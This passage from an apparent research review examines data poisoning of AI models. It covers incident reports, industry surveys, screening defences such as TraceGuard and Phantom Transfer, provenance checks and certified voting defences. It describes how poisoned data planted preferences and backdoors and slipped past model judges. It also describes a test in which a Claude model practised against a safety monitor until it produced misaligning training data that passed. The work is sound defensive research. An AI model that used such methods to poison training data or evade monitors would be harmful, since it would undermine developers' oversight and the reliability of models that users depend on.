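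TrustRAG did much better. Its released code still removed 98% of the PoisonedRAG passages when the question was deleted, along with about 12% of the clean ones. Deleting the question therefore doesn't defeat every filter. The experiments are also small, with four document collections, one search model and 40 test questions per collection, and Kumar and Sahaym had to generate most of the poison from published templates. They don't offer their own filter as a defence, because an adaptive attacker got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it.

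## Incident reports and industry surveys: how often attacks have been seen

Few cases of data poisoning have been confirmed, and the best-documented ones involved crowds of people or large numbers of reports, which are hard to hide. A case is stronger evidence when the system's operator vouches for it, because the operator can check the logs and training data. Outsiders can show that a system gives a false answer, but they usually have to guess why. Model exploitation is easier to document because the queries pass through the provider's servers, as they did in the copying campaigns against Claude.

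### Attacks that the operator confirmed

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter. The chatbot imitated a young American woman, and within hours it was posting racist and political messages. Tay first parroted users and later generated such conversations itself, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

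Microsoft's explanation of what happened to its chatbot Tay doesn't settle whether the incident was data poisoning, though people often cite it as the classic case. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The attack was poisoning if Tay learned insults from some users and later used them on others. If Tay only repeated insults because users told it to, the attack was a form of exploitation, which doesn't require any change to the model's parameters. Tay may have learned something, judging by the messages it generated itself, but those could also have been replies to provocative questions.

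Gmail's spam filter takes account of users' reports. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attacks made the filter worse. He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, running a new filter alongside the old one to compare their decisions, and requiring the new filter to pass a fixed test made up of known attacks and normal mail. These checks suit attacks that have to shift the filter's general behaviour, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

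Bursztein's examples of poisoning also include a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. The ratings were meant to lower the app's ranking, and he doesn't mention any model trained on them. If a specialist uses the term this loosely, survey respondents may well do the same.

### The "Basilisk Venom" claim

In *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator described what they called a real-world case of data poisoning in a language model. Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, keeps a public GitHub collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. When a request mentioned Pliny's online name, DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its restrictions, apparently without searching the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned the behaviour from the collection.

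They offer no evidence beyond the model's behaviour. The confirmation they cite is one of Figueroa's own posts on X, not a statement from DeepSeek or a search of its training data. Both also had an interest in the result, since Pliny wrote the collection and Figueroa works for 0DIN, which sells a scanner for weaknesses in AI systems.

They also point out that Dominick Romano, who hosts weekly online discussions about AI, predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to appear in new models. But developers collect text months before they release a model, so any text on the web, planted or not, would appear after a similar delay.

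Two tests could narrow down the cause. R1 is an open-weight model, so a researcher could rule out retrieval by running it on a computer with no internet connection. The researcher could then replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If the request still worked, it would be an ordinary jailbreak that didn't depend on the name.

If the real name was the only one that worked, the model must have learned something about Pliny, but not necessarily from the GitHub collection. People copy popular jailbreaks into forums, articles and other datasets, and a model trained on text about a famous jailbreaker might imitate one on request. A better test would check whether R1 can complete long passages that appear only in the collection. Nasr and colleagues used a similar test on ChatGPT.

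The "Basilisk Venom" claim is plausible but unproven. Even a match would show only that the collection was in the training data. To show that it weakened the model's refusals, someone would have to train the model with and without it, and only DeepSeek could easily do this for R1. Other researchers could test what such text can do by running the comparison on a smaller open model, but that wouldn't establish what happened to R1.

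### Artists and activists who poison openly

Some people contaminate training data openly, as a protest or to protect their own work. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, alters pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead image generators trained on them. Its developers, Shan and colleagues, reported in 2024 that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how the Stable Diffusion XL generator depicts a single subject. They presented the tool as a last defence for artists whose work companies copy despite requests not to. They tested it in a laboratory, where the altered pictures were certain to reach the model, so the result doesn't show that Nightshade has affected a commercial generator.

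Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, aims to damage AI models in general by getting web crawlers to collect poisoned pages, Futurism reports. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, says that five people are involved, some of them employees of large American AI companies. The pages probably contain code with hard-to-spot errors.

The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues encouraged the organisers but offers little support for their plan, because those documents taught the models one narrow behaviour that needed a trigger. General damage seems to depend much more on the share of poisoned data, as Halder and colleagues found. A million poisoned pages of 1,000 tokens each would make up only about 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, even if every page passed the filters. Futurism describes harm to models as theoretically possible if the project grew large enough.

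A Reddit group founded the same month had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this to people who asked whether he was dead. AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the claim, but it more likely retrieved the claim than learned it in training, as in the BBC's hot-dog trial. The summary comes from a search tool, and the article appeared only about ten weeks after the supposed death.

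Wilkowski (2026) gives a more harmless example in *AI poisoning*. In February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski accepts that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems but doubts that they count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

The main objection to these campaigns is that they harm bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. The people who read DuckDuckGo's false summary had not copied anyone's work. Faulty code could do more harm, because a programmer might put it into software that other people rely on. A plan to make models too unreliable to use can succeed only after users have received bad answers, though activists could reply that people need to learn not to trust these systems.

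The objection is weaker against Nightshade, because artists alter only their own pictures and the likely result is a wrong image. It is also weaker when the falsehood is an obvious joke. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. DuckDuckGo's software evidently failed to detect the satire, though human readers could recognize it.

| Case | Main source of the evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
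|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | Users worked together to make Tay post abuse | Whether the attack changed what Tay had learned |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Bursztein | At least four large attempts to mislead the filter | Whether any of them worked |
| DuckDuckGo, 2026 | AdNews | A planted falsehood reached users | Whether training played any part |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator | One request got past the model's restrictions | Whether the GitHub collection was the cause |
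| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Its organisers, through the press | The project's aims | Whether any model learned from its pages |

### Early surveys asked about fears, then about incidents

Surveys can pick up cases that companies never announce. Siva Kumar, Nyström and other Microsoft researchers interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for one of the first such surveys, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). When asked "Which attack would affect your org the most?", 10 organisations chose poisoning, more than any other attack. The researchers thought the fame of the chatbot Tay might be part of the reason, and one financial company mentioned Tay specifically.

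The organisations described their fears about attacks rather than attacks they had experienced. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The researchers also found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on those systems.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) report an anonymous survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning, recruited mostly through personal contacts and online communities. When asked "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?", 24 people (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked each of them to describe the most severe case.

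| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Misleading inputs to a finished model | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. Two of the three reports of misleading inputs concerned self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate.

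In the sample, 17.3% reported a circumvention, but only 1.4% described poisoning as their most severe case. The true share affected by poisoning could be somewhat higher, since poisoning might have been among the less severe incidents or the nine unclear ones. But follow-up questions can also rule out apparent cases, as when another participant described something "kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be a badly configured filter.

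### A quarter of companies?

The highest recent figure comes from IO, the company behind the compliance platform ISMS.online. It reported in 2025 that 26% of surveyed organisations in the UK and US had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers for IO, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). IO sells products that help companies manage such risks.

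IO describes data poisoning as hackers corrupting training data to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate results. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says attackers "seek to interfere" with the data, which would include failed attempts. The software company Oracle's definition, which Wilkowski quotes, also covers exploiting security weaknesses in an AI system. A manager who relied on that definition could answer yes to a survey question about data poisoning after an ordinary break-in.

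A company that answered yes could therefore have meant spam reports, fake reviews, a careless supplier, a false page that a search assistant retrieved, or data that went bad by accident. To find a planted backdoor, a company would have to identify the trigger or trace the poison in the data, which researchers struggle to do even with models they have poisoned themselves. It seems very unlikely that a quarter of companies have done this and almost none have published a case. Only 20% reported deepfake or cloning incidents in the same survey, which is surprisingly lower than the figure for poisoning, since a victim is much more likely to notice a fake video call than altered training data.

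A simple formula shows how little a survey percentage reveals by itself. Let p be the true share of organisations that attackers have poisoned, s the share of those that say yes, and f the share of all other organisations that say yes by mistake. The survey then measures

reported share = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

| True share, p | Victims who say yes, s | Others who say yes, f | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
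| 1% | 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 26% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 52% | 50% | 0% | 26% |

The 26% fits all three rows. IO interprets it as the middle row does, and suggests in Professional Security that there may be further cases nobody knows about, as in the bottom row. The results of Grosse and colleagues fit the top row better, because most of the people who said yes in their survey then described something else or gave no usable details.

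The most recent large survey, published in July 2026, asked about a broader category. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security services, sponsored and analysed it (IBM, 2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes interviews covering 602 organisations in 16 countries. All the organisations had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the results don't represent companies in general.

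Of these organisations, 21% reported an incident involving AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. IBM's announcement gives no figure for poisoning. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), both of which are weaknesses in the systems around a model.

Part of the rise from 13% to 21% may come from organisations recognising breaches they would previously have missed. In the previous edition, IBM (2025) reported that another 8% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered such a breach, a share as large as the whole increase.

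### Rare, unnoticed or unreported?

There are three possible reasons for the short list of confirmed cases, and they multiply:

confirmed cases = attacks × share noticed × share of those reported with proof.

The number of confirmed cases alone doesn't show how many attacks took place. Ten confirmed cases could result from ten attacks that victims all noticed and reported, or from 1,000 attacks if victims noticed a tenth of them and reported a tenth of those.

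Companies certainly leave some attacks unreported, since they have little to gain from announcing that someone has tampered with their product. Bursztein writes that Google regularly sees attempts to mislead Gmail's filter, but he gives dates for only four. If underreporting were the main reason so few attacks are known, anonymous surveys that asked for details should uncover many more. Grosse and colleagues ran such a survey and found two, although one person declined to take part because of confidentiality and some of the nine unclear answers may also reflect caution. A confidential reporting scheme that brought in many older, well-documented cases would be much stronger evidence that underreporting is the main reason.

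Attacks on companies' own models are probably rare. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that 71.6% worked on a project whose training data was closed to outsiders. Only 4.7% said that outsiders could reach both the training data and the model's inputs, which an attacker would normally need to do to plant and then use a backdoor. Criminals also have easier options, judging by the causes in IBM's survey.

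But closed data isn't always safe. Fewer than half of the practitioners with closed training data said that none of it came from public sources. And 48.1% of all participants fine-tuned models made by others, so a backdoor could come with the model. The survey also provides little information about chatbots trained on the open web. For web data, the best evidence that poisoning is rare is still the search by Carlini and colleagues for poisoned lapsed domains, which found none but was incomplete.

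The argument that attacks go unnoticed is based on experiments in which backdoored models usually passed standard tests. The confirmed cases fit this argument because they were easy to notice. Tay's messages were public, and the attacks on Gmail required huge numbers of false reports, while a few hundred documents in a web crawl would attract no attention. However, the list of confirmed cases would be just as short if nobody had planted such documents, so it doesn't show that they exist.

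Better searches could show whether attacks are rare or just go unnoticed. Suppose auditors checked 1,000 widely used models with a method known to catch half of all backdoors, and found none. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, the auditors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such models had a backdoor (3 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.006). Finding backdoors in models that had been in use for years would instead be strong evidence that earlier attacks had gone unnoticed. The calculation depends on knowing what share of real backdoors the method catches, and developers have so far measured that mostly on backdoors that researchers planted.

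## Trials of data screening and provenance checks

Developers can also screen their data for poison before they train. Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents in a training set of a billion, and the developer runs a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The screen catches 225 of the poisoned documents, misses 25 and wrongly flags about ten million clean ones. About one in 44,000 flagged documents is poisoned, so a reviewer who spent half a minute on each would need about 370 hours to find one.

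A developer who can discard every flagged document without reading it needs high recall but can accept low precision. Losing 1% of a web crawl matters little, since the ordinary filters that Graf and colleagues tested already reject about 94% of pages. Only 25 poisoned documents remain, and 100 were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

An attacker can respond by sending more poison. If the screen has recall R, getting n documents past it takes

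n/(1 − R)

documents, so 90% recall raises the number from 250 to 2,500. By Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments, that means 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. Recall of 50% would only double the attacker's work.

Discarding everything a screen flags is harder to justify in fine-tuning, where examples are expensive and a screen may remove one kind of example much more than others. In Boisvert and colleagues' trial, one screen would have removed half of the clean shop data. Developers also can't tell from the discarded documents whether anyone attacked. And the 90% recall has to hold for the poison the attacker uses, while developers can measure recall only on poison they already have.

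### How screens recognise poison

In the simplest screens, the developer divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in a trusted reference set. This makes it easy to spot a nonsense trigger that appears 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference set, but not a trigger made of common words.

A model judge is a language model that reads training examples and rates them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) contains instructions for a judge that goes through a fine-tuning set row by row and decides whether training on many similar rows would make a model drift towards behaviour its developers don't want. The judge must therefore predict an effect of training, which is harder than spotting an offensive sentence.

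Paraphrasing does not require detecting the poison. Another model rewrites every example to try to destroy whatever the poison depends on. This works best on poison that needs exact characters. In Graf and colleagues' test, paraphrasing left most of the product claims intact.

Other screens look for outliers in a neural network's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it turns each example. Activation clustering sorts these lists into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v along which the representations vary most, and gives example i the score

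sᵢ = (v·(hᵢ − μ))²,

where hᵢ is the example's representation and μ is the average. If the poisoned examples share a feature that moves them all the same way, v may line up with that movement and the poison will get the highest scores.

Whether it lines up depends on the poison share. Suppose the clean examples have variance σ² in some direction and the poison moves a share ε of the examples a distance d along it. The total variance in that direction is then

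σ² + ε(1 − ε)d².

If 5% of the examples are poisoned, they double the variance when their mean is about 4.6 standard deviations from the clean mean. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the distance would have to be 2,000 standard deviations. A developer can improve the odds of detection by checking one subject at a time, which raises the poisoned share if all the poison is on that subject. If every example is poisoned, the poison adds no variance because there is no separate group to find.

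### TraceGuard: high recall, with exceptions

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) screen training sets that pair images with text. They reason that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look natural, but that a small number of pairs must push the model in the same direction to have any effect. The poisoned pairs should therefore be related in ways that a screen can measure without training a model on them.

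One of their six measures compares an example's text with the text of similar pictures:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ similarity(textᵢ, textⱼ),

where the sum runs over the k = 10 pictures most like picture i. A photograph of a dog with a caption about boats would score low, because the pictures nearest to it have captions about dogs. Other measures count how often a phrase recurs across the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better.

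TraceGuard turns these measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It must then decide how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is. For each candidate fraction p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count inside the suspect group minus the average outside it, and picks the p that maximises

p(c − 2).

A larger group is better only as long as its members still differ clearly from the other examples. A final step adjusts the group, for instance by searching for more examples with the same unusual phrase.

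Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and removed 5.4% of the clean data. The competing filter with the highest recall caught 46.9% and removed 23.0%. TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90%, though in one setting it removed 16% of the clean examples. Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success measure of at most 1% in 13 settings. In one of those 13, the measure was already 0.02% before filtering, so that result is not evidence that TraceGuard worked.

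Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison cut it to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, who varied the images, the wording or both. When only the wording varied, TraceGuard still caught all the poison from two of the three attacks. For one of those two, varying the images as well cut recall to 1%, but the attack then succeeded only 8% of the time without any defence, down from 87%. For the third attack, two alternative wordings cut recall to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. The original version of that attack had succeeded only 31% of the time without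 a filter, so the new wordings recovered about half of the success rate lost to filtering.

The share of the data that is poisoned may matter more than any of this. When Li and colleagues varied that share for one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. An outsider who contributes to a large public dataset will rarely be able to poison close to 5% of it. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the examples from datasets with no poison, and 20% when the clean data came from mixed sources, so a developer can't treat a large amount of flagged data as a sign of an attack.

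### Phantom Transfer: poison that judges could not find

Screens like TraceGuard rely on poisoned examples having something visible in common. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poisoned data that seems to have no such common feature. They told a teacher model to love a particular target and to give brief answers to about 52,000 general requests. They arbitrarily chose Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any liking for it. The remaining answers were short and ordinary, such as that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

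Other models trained on these answers came to favour the target. Draganov and colleagues measured this by asking each model, in 50 different ways, to name its favourite thing of a given kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

The attack extends subliminal learning but doesn't need the teacher and student models to start from the same parameters. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed its preferences. The researchers suspect that models from different companies learn similar associations in pretraining, so faint habits of wording are linked to the same target in all of them. One answer that a judge caught was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", a British term. The signals that judges missed must be fainter, and nobody has identified them.

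Of the 11 defences in the paper, one just removes 10% of the data at random for comparison, and others are stronger and weaker versions of the same screen. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after some of these defences were applied.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts compared with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
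| Judge that knew the attack and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect, cutting the average from 60% to 33% in this model and from 57% to 39% in the full-sized GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing, although a developer could hardly accept a model that still had such a strong planted preference.

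The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though the researchers had told it how the attack worked and what the target was. A judge without that information flagged at most 1.2%, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. The screens could catch other attacks. Both the word counts and the judge caught every poisoned example of an older backdoor with an odd trigger word, and an informed judge also found every example of two attacks that hide coded messages in ordinary answers.

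The low detection rate was partly a result of the experiment's design, however, because the attackers cleaned each poisoned example three times with GPT-5.1 mini, the same model the defenders used as a judge. Real attackers could do the same with any judge they can query, so this is a fair test of a publicly available judge and a weaker test of one that the developer keeps private. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers.

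The larger limitation is that every example in the main datasets was poisoned. Methods such as spectral signatures had no clean majority to compare against, so their failure here is weak evidence of how they would perform on a mixed dataset. In a test on mixed data, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An outsider who adds a few hundred poisoned examples to a large public dataset would therefore probably achieve nothing.

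A supplier whose model generates a developer's fine-tuning data could poison the whole set, but it would still have trouble predicting the result. In further tests, the pro-Reagan data made one open-weight model name Reagan 96% of the time and a second one name him 6% of the time.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which half of 50,000 examples were poisoned, and it too survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. An attack with a trigger might work with a much smaller poisoned share, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen subliminal poison of that kind, but nobody has yet run these screens on such a mixture.

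### Practice against the monitor, and poison that looks useful

Anthropic has run a similar test on a monitor like the ones it uses. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misbehave. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. They describe the test as deliberately one-sided. The monitor is one of several defences, and an outside attacker would not normally have a copy. The result shows that an attacker with a copy can automate the search for data that passes, and the company can use the examples Claude found to improve the next monitor.

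Some poisoned examples pass screening because they are decent training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied companies that fine-tune models on conversations contributed by the public. Their attacker contributes harmless exchanges about mathematics that make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat other people's contributions. When 100 of these examples were added to 5,040 ordinary ones, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4% in one 14-billion-parameter model.

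The researchers ran three outlier detectors on the questions, the answers and the two together, and also tried a model judge. Half of these ten combinations caught no poison at all. The best caught 38.8% of the poisoned answers, and 36.9% of what it flagged was poison. Researchers often merge the two figures into an F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall),

which here is 0.378 out of a possible 1. The judge caught about 4%. Fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it did no better than picking at random.

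Removing 39% of the poisoned examples would probably not have helped, because 50 worked as well as 100 in the same 14-billion-parameter model, with 8.8% of questions recovered.

Screening might work better in practice than it did in this trial, for two reasons. First, Furukawa and Oprea set the outlier detectors to flag only 2% of the examples, matching the true amount of poison, and a developer willing to discard 20% would presumably catch more. Second, the judge rated general qualities such as safety, privacy and relevance, and had no description of the attack. The poison includes requests for the model to write a question, which are unusual in a dataset of questions with answers. A judge told to look for such requests might do much better, but only until the attacker switched to another form of poison.

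### Checking where data came from

Provenance tools don't need to recognise poison, because they check a file's history instead of its content.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on the security of AI data. The guidance aims to keep data trustworthy and resistant to tampering, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, states in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) that the guidance covers every phase from development to operation. The NSA lists digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure among the recommended measures.

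Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* lists the guidance's ten actions. The first is to use authoritative sources as far as possible and keep a signed database of where the data came from. The second is to use checksums and cryptographic hashes to check that data has not changed in storage or transit, and the third is to digitally sign each trusted revision. A checksum catches accidental damage, and a cryptographic hash also catches tampering, because an attacker can't feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

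| Tool | What it establishes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | Later tampering, such as a new picture on a lapsed domain | Anything harmful when the hash was made |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved this version | Altered copies and fake releases | A stolen key, a hijacked publisher or a dishonest one |
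| Source record | Where each item came from and who changed it | Other material from a source already known to be bad | A bad source that nobody suspects, or a false entry |

A hash check detects effectively 100% of files altered after the hash was recorded, and no content screen is guaranteed to do as well. It also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a picture that a website has resized, so developers who insist on matching hashes will lose some good data.

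Most of the web attacks researchers have studied happen before the data is hashed, so checking the hash can't reveal them. If a Wikipedia article contains a vandal's edit when Wikipedia makes its snapshot, the snapshot's hash will match the vandalized text. A crawler records the address of a page but not who wrote the comments on it, so a comment planted on a reputable site can seem as trustworthy as the site itself. A supplier could also sign a Phantom Transfer dataset with its own key, and the signature would be valid.

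Source records are most useful once a developer has found a poisoned example. A developer who can trace the example to an account can remove everything else from that account, including examples that no judge would have flagged. Attackers can limit these removals by using many accounts, as the companies accused of copying Claude did.

### A genuine signature on malicious software

Attacks on software packages in 2026 showed the gap that a hijacked publisher leaves in provenance checks. On 29 May, attackers used a compromised account on GitHub, a site that hosts source code, to put malicious code into packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. The packages were on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the break-in to a code editor extension that contained malware.

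Microsoft's security team investigated the attack and counted 32 malicious packages in more than 90 versions (Microsoft, 2026). The attackers, who called their campaign Miasma, published the packages through Red Hat's normal automated release process, which attached authentic provenance signatures to them. Once installed, the code stole passwords and access keys and tried to use them to infect more packages.

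A user who checked one of those signatures would have found it valid and correctly concluded that the package came from Red Hat's release process. But the signature couldn't show who was controlling that process or whether the code was safe.

A similar attack had taken place on 11 May. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for provenance records, reports that the attack began with 42 packages and spread to more than 170, including some from the French AI company Mistral. The attackers took a temporary credential from the memory of the machine that builds the packages and used it to sign their own versions, which were then indistinguishable from genuine ones.

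The SLSA project disputes reports that these packages met its Build Level 3. It says the signatures were valid, but the build system did not isolate its processes well enough to qualify. That distinction didn't help the people who relied on the signatures, because a valid signature didn't tell them how well the build system was protected. Better isolation might not have protected Red Hat either. According to the company, the attackers changed the source code itself, so even a perfectly isolated system would have built and signed the malicious version.

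Microsoft warned in early June that the infection could reach thousands of projects that depend on the packages. After finishing its investigation, Red Hat said that the packages were meant for developing its own web console, that none of its products contained a compromised version, and that customers didn't need to do anything. Red Hat has an interest in playing the incident down, and Microsoft sells products that detect such attacks. The companies were also describing different things, since Red Hat's findings on its own products don't show how many outsiders installed the packages.

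Provenance records did help in the clean-up. Red Hat could rule out its own products because it had recorded which package versions went into each one. A developer with equally good records of its training data could work out within hours which of its models had been trained on a poisoned release.

Miasma attacked software, and neither company reports that it altered any training data or model. But a dataset with signed revisions has the same weak point, because anyone who takes over the maintainer's account can sign a poisoned revision. Recovery would also be harder. Red Hat removed the bad versions from the registry, and users could replace them with clean ones, but a developer who had already trained on a poisoned release would have to retrain or look for the damage in the finished model.

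Screening and provenance checks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Suppose a developer has a billion documents and good reason to trust the sources of 99% of them. Only ten million then need screening, and a 1% false-positive rate removes 100,000 clean documents instead of ten million. The developer could therefore use a much stricter screen. Even one that wrongly flagged a fifth of the untrusted documents would remove just 0.2% of the whole set. This benefit depends on the trusted 99% being clean, and a hijacked publisher or a malicious comment on a reputable page would put poison in the part that nobody screens.

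## Trials of robust training and of checks on finished models

Some poisoned data will get past any screen or come from a source the developer trusts. The developer can still train the model in a way that limits the data's effect, or search the finished model for signs of poisoning.

### A vote among many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided up the training data to build a certified defence, meaning one with a proof of how much poison it can withstand. Suppose a developer splits the data into 1,000 parts, trains one classifier on each, and labels every input by majority vote. An inserted example lands in only one part, so it can affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two.

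If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, an attacker needs about

(n₁ − n₂)/2

insertions to change the answer. With 600 votes against 300, and the other 100 scattered, the first 149 insertions can't change it. The 150th could bring about a tie at 450 votes each, and the rule for breaking ties then decides.

The proof requires each example's own content to determine which part it goes into. Otherwise a single insertion could move other examples into different parts and affect many classifiers at once. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes how a hash function assigns examples by content. Training must also be deterministic, so that a classifier comes out exactly the same if its part of the data hasn't changed. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which can affect two parts, so the same lead of 300 votes protects against only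 about 75 alterations.

The proof doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it holds even against adaptive attackers. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained without poison. The proof guarantees only that the poison doesn't change the result of the vote, so the result will still be wrong if it would have been wrong with clean data.

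Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they certified at least half against only nine. A unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers can be certified against at most 500 insertions, so the MNIST result required splitting the 60,000 training images into more than 1,000 parts. Each classifier therefore learned from fewer than 60 images, which is enough to recognise digits fairly well but too few to recognise photographs.

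The lethal dose conjecture generalises this. It proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. The vote comes within a constant factor of that limit if the developer uses the most data-efficient learner available, so if the conjecture is true, further work on voting can improve the guarantee only by that factor. One such improvement, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), cuts the data into smaller pieces and uses each to train several classifiers. Other variants train on random subsets and give guarantees that hold with a certain probability.

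Language models need so much data that N/n is small. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens into 1,000 parts would leave 5.5 billion for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 275 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the one the developers trained. Training all 1,000 small models would not be unusually expensive, because together they would process the same data once. But every answer would require running all of them, and each would be far less capable than a single large model. With a trillion tokens per model, there would be five models, and even a unanimous vote would guarantee the answer against only two inserted documents.

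Voting on free text is also awkward because two good answers rarely match word for word. The models would have to vote on each token, and an attacker who changed one close vote could steer the rest of the answer.

The guarantee is probably much too pessimistic about real attacks, because it assumes that one poisoned document can take over a whole model. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, even 100 were too few. If that also held for smaller models, 250 poisoned documents could take over at most two of the 1,000 models, though the certificate would still count 250 votes as lost.

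### Separating poison by how fast a model learns it

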